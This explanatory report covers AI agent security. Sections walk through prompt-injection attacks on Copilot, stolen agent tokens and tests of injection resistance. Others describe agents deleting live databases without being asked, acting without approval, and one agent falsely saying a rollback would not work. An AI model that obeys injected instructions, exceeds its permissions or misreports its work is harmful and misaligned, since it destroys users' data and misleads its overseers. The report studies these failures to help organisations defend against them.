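In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes the attack, which Aim named EchoLeak. The attacker sends an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions. Copilot scans the user's mail in the background, so the user doesn't have to click on anything. It then follows the instructions, searches internal files for sensitive data, and hides where the instructions came from. The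 attack could reach emails, spreadsheets and chats.

Copilot's protections, meant to limit each user to their own files, did little here, presumably because Copilot was working for the victim, who was entitled to open the files. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss blamed the design of agents in general, which process trusted and untrusted text together. He told Goldman to imagine "a person that does everything he reads."

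SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it centrally and stated that no customers were affected. The fix took five months, with a first attempt in April and further problems in May. Gruss attributed part of the delay to the time it took to explain a new kind of flaw to the right teams. Customers were safe because the first people known to have found the flaw reported it. During those five months, a company using Copilot could not have known that an email could expose its files.

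The repair did not remove the underlying weakness. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes SearchLeak, which researchers disclosed in June 2026 and which also relied partly on prompt injection. The victim had to click a link this time, but the link led to a Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious addresses might have missed it. An attacker could have taken emails, stored files and one-time login codes. An attacker who also had a stolen password could have used such a code to enter accounts that Copilot can't open.

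### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. EchoLeak is one example, and the procurement agent in the hypothetical case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is another. The case shows how an organisation can build a confused deputy without noticing.

An organisation gives its procurement agent broad access because granting access one system at a time would cause delays. Everything works, and over the following months other agents come to rely on its output and stop checking it.

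Suppose an attacker compromises a low-risk tool, such as a currency converter. Nobody guards it as closely as the payment system, because it can't move money. But the agent can move money, and it reads whatever the converter returns. By sending carefully worded requests through the converter, the attacker gets the agent to do things that an ordinary employee could not.

The agent changes a supplier's contract and approves a payment. The payment system confirms that the procurement agent is allowed to approve payments, but nothing checks who requested this one, so no alert goes off. An auditor can see from the log that the agent approved the payment, but not that the request came from the currency converter.

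The mistake is to check the deputy's authority but not that of the person behind the request. In ordinary software, programmers can fix this by sending the original requester's identity along with each request. Checking that person's rights would also prevent a simpler case in the same guidance, in which a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs, even though the insider isn't in the group allowed to touch them.

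The procurement agent is harder to fix because it is harder to identify who is making a request. The agent combines its instructions, supplier emails, old records and the converter's output into one text and acts on all of it. This is why David C describes language models as "inherently confusable".

He recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the wholesaler's assistant could not pay an invoice when it reads a supplier's email, because the supplier has no rights over the wholesaler's bank account. That is safe, but the firm bought the assistant to pay invoices. The firm could instead allow a payment only if it matches a purchase order in records that suppliers can't edit. The email could then prompt only a payment the firm had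 already decided to make.

### Credentials that work for whoever has them

An attacker who steals an agent's credential doesn't need to mislead the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that organisations often leave secret keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. Agents can also keep permissions after the reason for them has gone. In another of their scenarios, a customer support agent checks its permissions once, when it starts up, and reuses the answer. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent keeps using sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and from there the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

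In 2025, attackers stole credentials on a large scale from Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies run on their websites. Drift's maker, Salesloft, let customers connect the chatbot to other services, such as the customer database Salesforce. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets one service use another on a customer's behalf without a password. Anyone who has the token can use the connection until someone cancels it.

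According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that linked Drift to its customers' applications. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reported that the operation affected up to 700 Salesloft customers. The attackers also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Some affected companies believe the attackers wanted customer contact and support information for later attacks.

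On 20 August, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Reconnecting cancelled the old tokens, but Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the alert did not mention that they had been stolen. Google warned of the theft six days later. According to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens and removed Drift from Salesforce's app store, and Google disabled the link to its mail service. Customers were advised to replace the credentials for every application connected to Drift, including Salesforce.

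The attackers did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce, and there is no sign that they manipulated the chatbot. How well Drift worked as an AI system made no difference, because any marketing program with the same tokens would have exposed its customers in the same way. The problem is older than AI, but AI products add to it because their owners have good reason to keep connecting accounts. Those 700 companies separately decided to trust one chatbot, and together they left Salesloft with a very valuable collection of tokens.

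### Tools and software from other companies

Agents depend on tools written by other people, which give an attacker more ways to influence an agent than a stolen token does. An ordinary program that calls a currency converter can use the result only as a number, but an agent receives text, which may contain instructions. The model also reads each tool's description when choosing between tools, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name close to a legitimate one. Some tools also download new components while they run, so a tool may become unsafe after the company has approved it.

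Outside software can also endanger systems other than agents. In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI-based cyber security to the US government and companies, revealed that it had broken into business systems at Anthropic. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers first tried for several days without success. Their AI agents then got in within 12 hours by exploiting flaws in third-party business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer information, and internal messages.

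Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached what it calls a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says its source code, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customers' conversations with Claude were not exposed. It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* adds that Anthropic took the affected software offline until its makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

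The two companies disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it did, as Anthropic's programme for rewarding outside researchers requires. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to a minimum. Both have something to gain from their version, since an alarming report is good advertising for Cathedral, as Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post* and concluded that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. Infobae also rightly notes that the monitoring detected the intruders but didn't keep them away from the salaries.

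Infobae describes a similar entry into OpenAI in July 2026. Three researchers from Hacktron AI started with a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum and reached the company's internal code in under 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, and OpenAI paid them a reward of $6,500.

In both cases the attacker used AI as a tool and the weak points were in ordinary software, so neither involved hijacking an agent. They still matter to companies that use agents because they show how cheaply a small team can now search for a weak supplier. The low-risk tool in the procurement scenario used to be protected partly because it wasn't worth an attacker's effort. If a search costs a few thousand dollars and takes a few days, attackers can afford to try targets like this too.

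### When one AI system relies on another

Agents often pass work to each other. If agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who controls B can affect A and everything that relies on A. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a chain of planning, retrieval and execution agents in which partial failures cause one agent to produce false output that the next treats as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which feeds instructions back into the system and compromises a second agent.

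This scenario is hypothetical, but Liu and Gao (2026) measured one part of it in *Trusting the Tool*, which tested how AI models that look for security flaws in code respond to false reports from another tool. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions (self-contained pieces of a program), each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, supplied notes on which safety checks the function performs. Liu and Gao gave eleven model configurations the same code with different notes. Some notes were true, while others falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present or that a check added by the repair was missing.

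Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points in one model and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the models tended to look for the check and find it, and their answers disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. People can similarly miss a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it.

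An attacker who controls the first tool would naturally have it report that all is well, which is the kind of claim the models examined least. This weak scrutiny also means that two checks may protect less than they appear to. For example, if a scanner misses 20% of flaws, an AI auditor working alone misses 40%, and their misses are independent, 8% of flaws get past both. But if the scanner wrongly reports each flaw it misses as safe, and this lowers the auditor's detection rate by 19 points, the auditor misses 59% of those flaws and about 12% of all flaws get through.

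Telling the models to be sceptical did not help reliably. The most promising wording failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new data. They got better results when the model first checked each note against the code, then did the audit in a second request with the refuted notes marked. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could be due to chance.

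The models in this study audited single functions in isolation, and the false notes came from a conventional tool, so the effects may differ in size for agents that exchange plans or payment requests. The models could also check every claim against the code, whereas an agent that receives another agent's assurance about a supplier often has nothing to check it against.

### How often injected instructions succeed

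The best recent figures for prompt injection come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs. It compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. The testers wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent encountered hidden instructions during a task, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

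| Agent and mode | Successful attacks out of 720 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with an automated check on actions | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated review | 42 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 137 | 19.03% |

Without the automated check, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of their resistance in this test came from the models themselves. The automated review mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting successful attacks by about 69%. At least for this kind of attack, a company choosing an agent may learn more from asking about the model than about the review feature.

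Anthropic's own product was again among those tested, although the company did not see the scenarios beforehand. All the agents used the same browser connection, built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards that each company includes in its own browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of its automated review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The comparison between companies is therefore less certain than the general finding that the best agents now resist nearly all attacks of this kind.

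### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

The 720 attempts provide less evidence than 720 independent trials would. If a scenario that fails once usually fails all ten times, they are closer to 72 independent trials. With no successes in 72 trials, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 4% at the usual 95% confidence level, compared with about 0.4% for 720 independent trials.

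Attackers can also try again, and each attempt may take only an email. If attacks succeed 0.09% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has about a 59% chance that at least one works. At a 5.83% success rate, ten attempts give a 45% chance. The same calculation applies to an attacker who sends one message to each of 1,000 companies and doesn't care which one it compromises.

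More important, a real attacker can change the attack after seeing it fail, and would tune it against the agent the target company uses. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them unchanged on the others, so its results show how well the newer agents resist attacks designed for a different model.

Attackers may be able to get vulnerable code past AI code reviewers by rewriting the description that accompanies a proposed change. Liu and Gao cite a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which crude descriptions sometimes backfired by arousing suspicion, but repeated refinement got 32 of 33 real flaws past the reviewers. Liu and Gao also cite a study by Thornton in which misleading comments in code had no significant effect on leading models across 100 samples. The two studies differ in more than the attacker's persistence, so the contrast only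 suggests that persistence matters.

Anthropic's automated check did worse against people who were looking for its weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the check missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened it using some of Apollo's successful attacks, the overall miss rate fell to 7%. That is not the rate at which attacks succeed in practice, because these attacks were much more malicious than ordinary use and the test excluded the model's own resistance. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened check caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks used to strengthen it.

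David C expects most attackers to need several tries, and recommends that organisations log failed tool requests because these may reveal an attack in its early stages. This works if the attacker practises on the target's own agent. However, a criminal could practise elsewhere. Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned before they found EchoLeak, and a criminal could do similar work on a copy bought with an ordinary subscription. The target company might then see only the attempt that works.

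## What has gone wrong when AI agents held real access and nobody attacked them?

Agents have deleted live databases, interrupted a cloud service and led staff to expose private data, all without an attacker. In most of these cases, the agent could do more than its users realised, and the users had relied on written rules that nothing enforced. The best-documented case happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles.

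### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The next day, before he knew whether he would get his data back, the company's founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

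The agent came across a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses. The agent sent Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the volume and the live database were gone.

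Railway checked only that the token was valid. Abdelwahab explains in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token had the widest access Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older route the agent used had no such delay. The backups Crane could see were also deleted because Railway kept them in the same volume. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

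Within ten minutes, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had tests for it. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

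Railway kept separate copies at another site in case of disasters. Abdelwahab writes that the customer now has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also reports an apparently full recovery. Techzine states that PocketOS could not fully recover the data, but Railway's account and the later reports contradict this. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in touch.

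The copies had presumably existed all weekend, while PocketOS's customers worked from memory and old emails, but neither Crane nor the Railway staff he dealt with seemed to know about them. Before the deletion, Crane had believed he was better protected than he was ("I thought we were protected", he told ABC News).

He was also lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, who had accidentally deleted data from inside a database, asked for the same kind of rescue. That customer was told that the cases were very different, because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with PocketOS's database password might therefore have done damage that Railway could not repair.

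Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that every token can do everything, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for one project or one environment, but admits that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, but Crane wanted one that limited what the holder could do, for example by allowing changes to web addresses but not the deletion of storage.

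### Six more accidents

The other cases have less complete records, and two of them rest on brief reports.

| Case | What the agent could reach | What people relied on | What failed | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | A live company database | A declared freeze and an order to show changes first | The agent deleted the database during the freeze | The data, by a method the agent had said would not work |
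| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | A live service, with an engineer's permissions | Permissions that they expected to be narrower | The agent deleted and rebuilt the environment | The service, reportedly after 13 hours |
| Meta, March 2026 | An internal discussion forum | A label showing that the answer came from a bot | An engineer followed wrong advice and exposed data | Proper access limits, after almost two hours |
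| Supabase database, July 2026 | A live database, with unrestricted rights | Apparently, backups and a separate test environment | The agent mistook the live system for the test one | Part of the data |
| Australian gym, reported August 2026 | A gym's booking system | The gym's ordinary booking rules | The agent cancelled a stranger's place | Nothing, since the agent could not restore the place |
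| Television edit, October 2026 | A production server | Apparently, a backup | The agent wiped a finished season | Apparently not the finished edit |

Replit is a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software. Nine days into a project there, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business network SaaStr, found that the agent had deleted his live database, according to Tom's Hardware. SFist (2025) reports that he had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. He tried anyway, and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY. The Stack quotes what appear to be Replit's own instructions, which state that a rollback includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

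The Amazon case is disputed. GeekWire reports that four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system in its cloud division, AWS, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was an employee's error in setting up access controls, "not AI". It added that the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region and that no customers had contacted it about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

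These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's explains why the deletion was possible and the *Financial Times* report explains why it was attempted. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required. Amazon later made such review mandatory for access to live systems.

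An engineer at Meta asked an AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see employee and user data they were not authorised to see. The agent did not touch the data itself. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the exposure and says other security issues contributed to the incident's severity rating. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), said that a disclaimer identified the bot and that further checks by the engineer would have prevented the exposure.

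A disclaimer is weak protection. In Skitka's simulator, adding the word "Verify" to every message did not change how many mistakes people accepted. An agent with no privileges in a system can still damage it when a person who has them follows its bad advice. Amazon described a similar accident in its retail business in March 2026, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company says this was the only one of several recent incidents to involve AI. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting.

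An Australian called Andrew used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with a Claude model to book gym classes. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, he asked whether the agent could move him up from fourth place on a waiting list. The agent replied that it had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place, as a test. Andrew told it to undo this, but it couldn't. The Australian government's signals agency, ASD (2026), cites the case as an example of an agent achieving a goal in a way that its user did not intend or approve.

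The evidence on the last two cases is thinner. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, then admitted the mistake. Crane had stressed that he was using the best model on sale in April. Opus 5 was newer, so using a better model did not prevent this kind of confusion. In the television case, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent deleting something other than a database.

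### An instruction is not an enforced limit

An instruction is text the model reads that makes some actions less likely. An enforced limit is a check outside the model that refuses a request whatever the model produces. For example, a firm gives an instruction when it tells its agent never to pay more than $500, but it has an enforced limit only if something like its bank rejects any payment above $500 from the agent's account.

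People can easily mistake an instruction for a block because both usually have the same result. An agent told to pay only small bills leaves large ones alone, just as it would if the bank were blocking them. The results differ only when the model goes wrong.

If an agent obeys an instruction 99.9% of the time that it matters, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 such occasions is about 63%. The bank's limit would hold every time, provided the bank had set it up correctly. The firm could check the limit by attempting one large payment, but no single test can show that an agent will obey an instruction next time.

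Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only an instruction. Replit later introduced automatic separation of development and live databases and a "planning-only" mode, according to Fortune (2025), which suggests that nothing had enforced the freeze. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the failure to a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode, so this user may have had some reason to expect a real limit.

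The rule that Crane's agent broke was narrower than he makes it sound. It told the agent not to run destructive or irreversible "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A person would understand that the rule also covered worse actions, as the agent acknowledged in its later explanation. But people who write rules never think of every case, so an agent can cause a disaster while following the exact wording of every rule.

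That explanation, which Crane calls a confession, deserves some caution. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* recommends taking parts of the story "with a grain of salt" because they come from the chatbot. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. The text is decent evidence of which rules the agent had received, but much weaker evidence of why it deleted the volume. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked", a claim no more reliable than its statement about the rollback.

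The gym's software did not let one customer make a booking or join a waiting list on another's behalf, but it had no such check on cancellations. The agent was therefore able to cancel the stranger's place that evening, but the software blocked it when it tried to put the stranger back.

Enforced limits can have gaps too. Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours, but only those made through its website. The tests Cooper mentioned may have had a similar gap. If Cooper meant the continuous tests that Abdelwahab describes, they covered Railway's own built-in agent, which had nothing to do with the deletion.

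### Permissions nobody had measured

Crane thought his token could only change web addresses, but it could delete any volume in the account. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that its engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In both cases, someone inferred what a permission allowed from its purpose, and nobody checked.

Giving a credential more access than it needs is an old mistake, and it may do no harm for years. A person who uses a token to change web addresses has no reason to find out that it can also delete storage. But an agent stuck on a task may try anything it can access. Abdelwahab makes a related point, that people know why they are running a command, while an agent works from its interpretation of the task, which can drift.

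This partly answers Amazon's argument that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It could have, but most developer tools do only what someone has told them to do. If an agent is more likely than a person to use a permission it doesn't need, connecting one to a misconfigured role makes that role more dangerous.

Suppose an engineer has 40 permissions and needs 12 for her work. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance in any week that she misuses one of the other 28, she will probably never do so in her career. If an agent with the same permissions has a 1 in 500 chance per week, a company running 50 such agents should expect about five misuses a year. These numbers are invented. A real company would have to count the engineer's permissions to know how many she has, and none of the companies in these cases seems to have done that beforehand.

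### How much blame belongs to whom

The PocketOS deletion would not have happened if the agent had asked before deleting, if the token had allowed less access, or if Railway's older route had included the delay. Since any one of these changes would have prevented the whole loss, it makes little sense to split the blame into percentages. It is more useful to ask who could have prevented it most easily, given what they knew.

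By that test, Railway bears the most blame for the scale of the damage. It already delayed deletions made on its website and could protect every customer by extending the delay to deletions made by other means, which it did within days. Crane could hardly have guessed the token's reach, but the warning about backups was in the documentation, and he could have kept a recent copy somewhere else. In his post, he blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and says little about his own part.

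The agent is to blame for starting the deletion. A contractor who found someone else's key in a drawer and used it to demolish a storeroom could not excuse himself by saying that the key worked. Software can't answer for its actions, so the responsibility passes to Anthropic and Cursor, which made and sold it, or to whoever chose to use it (how the law divides it is a separate matter). Security companies tend to play down the agent's role. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, calls the deletion an access control failure "enabled by unconstrained autonomy". Keeper sells access control, but his diagnosis identifies something customers can change, whereas they can do very little about a model's judgement.

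Replit supplied the agent and hosted the database, so Lemkin had fewer ways to protect himself than Crane. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion "should never be possible". In the Amazon case, the company made its own agent, ran the cloud service and employed the engineer. Calling the incident "user error" therefore moves the blame from one part of Amazon to another, and perhaps away from a product that Amazon also sells.

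People also disagree about how much Andrew is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that he had invited trouble by asking for first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. But Australia's ABC, which broke the story, reported that the agent had cancelled the stranger's booking before Andrew asked for first place. It is fair to blame Andrew in part for letting an agent experiment on a system that other people used. The booking company is responsible for the missing check, but neither Andrew nor the company chose to remove the stranger.

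### Why these cases give no failure rate

The failure rate can't be calculated because the number of accidents and the number of similar tasks agents carried out are both unknown. If agents with access to live systems carried out 100 million tasks over the period of these cases, and 1,000 ended in a serious accident, the rate would be one in 100,000. If 100,000 had ended in a serious accident, the rate would be one in 1,000, but the news could have looked much the same because reporters would still have covered only a handful.

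The accidents that become public are also unusual. Crane wrote his post while he thought the data might be gone, and it drew more than 6.8 million views. If Railway had restored the data on Friday evening, few people outside PocketOS might have heard of the deletion. The Amazon and Meta accidents became public because insiders talked to reporters or shared documents. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that "many more incidents" are happening quietly in businesses. He is probably right, though his company benefits if people believe it.

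Selective reporting can also exaggerate how often AI agents make mistakes compared with people, because a database deleted by an agent is more likely to make the news than one deleted by an engineer. These cases therefore can't show whether agents make more mistakes than people. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this is weak reassurance without a published count of mistakes made with and without them.

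Even a good comparison of error rates would not be enough to predict the damage, because agents may make many more changes than people did. Suppose engineers at a company cause one serious accident in every 10,000 changes, and agents cause half as many, one in every 20,000. If the engineers used to make 10,000 changes a year by hand and their agents now make 100,000, the company has gone from one serious accident a year to five.

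The closest thing to a rate of unauthorised actions by AI agents comes from tests. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 such actions in 122 test runs. Some runs may have included several, so at most 16% included any. Researchers often design such tests to tempt an agent into overstepping, and an unauthorised action may be harmless, so the figure doesn't measure the risk in ordinary use.

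A single case can still disprove a claim that something cannot happen. Cooper and Masad both said the deletion should not have been possible, and their customers had presumably assumed the same. A company whose agent has a similar token and similar backups doesn't need a failure rate to know that one request could delete both its data and the backups it can see.

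## How much control over critical infrastructure is AI being given, and what is known about the risk?

Utilities mostly use AI to forecast demand, look for faults and advise control room operators. In a few places, mainly in water treatment and data centre cooling, AI changes equipment settings itself. No power or water outage appears to have been publicly traced to an AI system's own decision, but too little is recorded for this to be very reassuring.

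### Why a pump is not like a database

Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. The main official guidance on using AI there is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies from seven countries. Its examples include computers that run dams, treat wastewater and direct road traffic, where a wrong command can injure someone or wreck a machine. PocketOS got its database back because Railway had kept a copy, but a burnt-out transformer can't be restored from a backup.

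Much of the equipment is also old and may not record data in any standard format, so an AI system may have to work from incomplete information about the plant. Some control tasks have strict time limits, and a response time that is acceptable in office work may be too slow to protect a turbine.

The biggest difference between infrastructure and office software may be that stopping infrastructure can be dangerous. An office can usually suspend a faulty program while somebody investigates. If a water plant shuts off its chemical pumps, it must either stop supplying water or send out water it hasn't treated properly. A power grid has to match generation to consumption from moment to moment, so disconnecting a working power station can unbalance it. Switching off the AI therefore helps only if a person or another system is ready to run the equipment.

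According to CISA, the AI models used close to the machinery in critical infrastructure are typically predictive ones, trained on measurements such as temperature and pressure. Large language models are usually used in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant. But suppliers increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, and some of these devices need an internet connection. A utility that replaces a worn-out controller could therefore also acquire AI and a larger attack surface.

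### From forecasts to direct control

Water treatment plants are an example of how delegation to AI can grow. A plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes the fine dirt in river water clump together so that filters can remove it. The right dose depends on the condition of the water.

| What the plant delegates | What the AI system does | What the operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts muddy water after tonight's rain | Decides whether to prepare for it |
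| Sorting | Ranks one pump's alarm above 30 others | Investigates, probably from the top |
| Recommending | Proposes raising the dose from 20 to 26 milligrams per litre | Accepts or rejects the change |
| Acting within limits | Changes the dose, but never beyond 15 to 30 | Watches, and can take over |
| Running the process | Sets doses, valves and filters without asking | Steps in on noticing a problem |

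The documented uses of AI in electricity are mostly forecasting and sorting. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities in New York use AI to predict outages and electricity use, and that the New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone images for managing vegetation. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to spot possible equipment problems early. These tools don't control equipment, but an operator who relies on AI to rank alarms may never look at the low-ranked ones.

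AI recommendations are reaching control rooms more slowly. ERCOT operates most of the Texas grid, and its paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that can give its operators recommendations in real time. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and Amazon Web Services are testing tools for grid operators in the laboratory's operations centre, away from the live grid. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes an attempt to combine language models with knowledge of physics, because language models on their own can invent answers.

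Some accounts suggest AI already does more. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* says grid operators have started using AI to isolate faults, and HSToday describes AI systems "managing energy distribution". Neither names a utility, so it is hard to tell whether a person approves each step.

South Korea has given AI the most control over water treatment. *AI Water Treatment Plant*, by the state water corporation K-water, describes a plant at Hwaseong that operates autonomously, after a pilot that ended in April 2022. The American Water Works Association reports after a visit that AI runs the major treatment processes there, including the inlet valves. Notes published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government list a capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day, a staff of 25 and a plan to introduce the system at 43 plants. According to the same notes, people are minimally involved in setting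 the chemical doses. The plant therefore belongs in the last row of the table, at least for dosing.

The city of Daejeon has given AI a narrower job. Its Wolpyeong plant was due to begin full operation of an AI system for dosing coagulant in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. The system adjusts the dose automatically from live measurements such as the water's cloudiness and temperature. The construction and environmental company SK ecoplant went directly from having its AI suggest settings to operators to letting it choose and apply them without operators, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*.

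Google's data centres made the same move earlier. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* explains that Google's system began in 2016 by recommending cooling settings, which staff put into effect. By 2018 it controlled the cooling directly. In MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Google's head of data centres said managers had few concerns about the change because they trusted the earlier system. Two years of good recommendations are evidence of the system's reliability, but staff could still reject bad ones during that time. To judge how the system will do alone, a company would have to look at the recommendations that staff rejected and ask what would have happened if the system had carried them out.

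Google also added controls to stop the system from harming the cooling. Equinix, which runs data centres for other companies, similarly uses AI to make small changes to airflow, with guardrails that keep them within safe operating ranges (Benitez, 2026, *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*). If those limits are right, the worst result should be a modest waste of electricity.

Health care is harder to classify because one product can both give advice and take action. HSToday describes Amazon's Health AI agent, which the company extended to more than 200 million Prime members in 2026. The agent interprets laboratory results, manages appointments and supports prescriptions, without a clinician taking part in every routine exchange. It acts when it changes an appointment and advises when it explains a result, though a patient is less able than a doctor to check that advice.

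### What CISA and its partners advise

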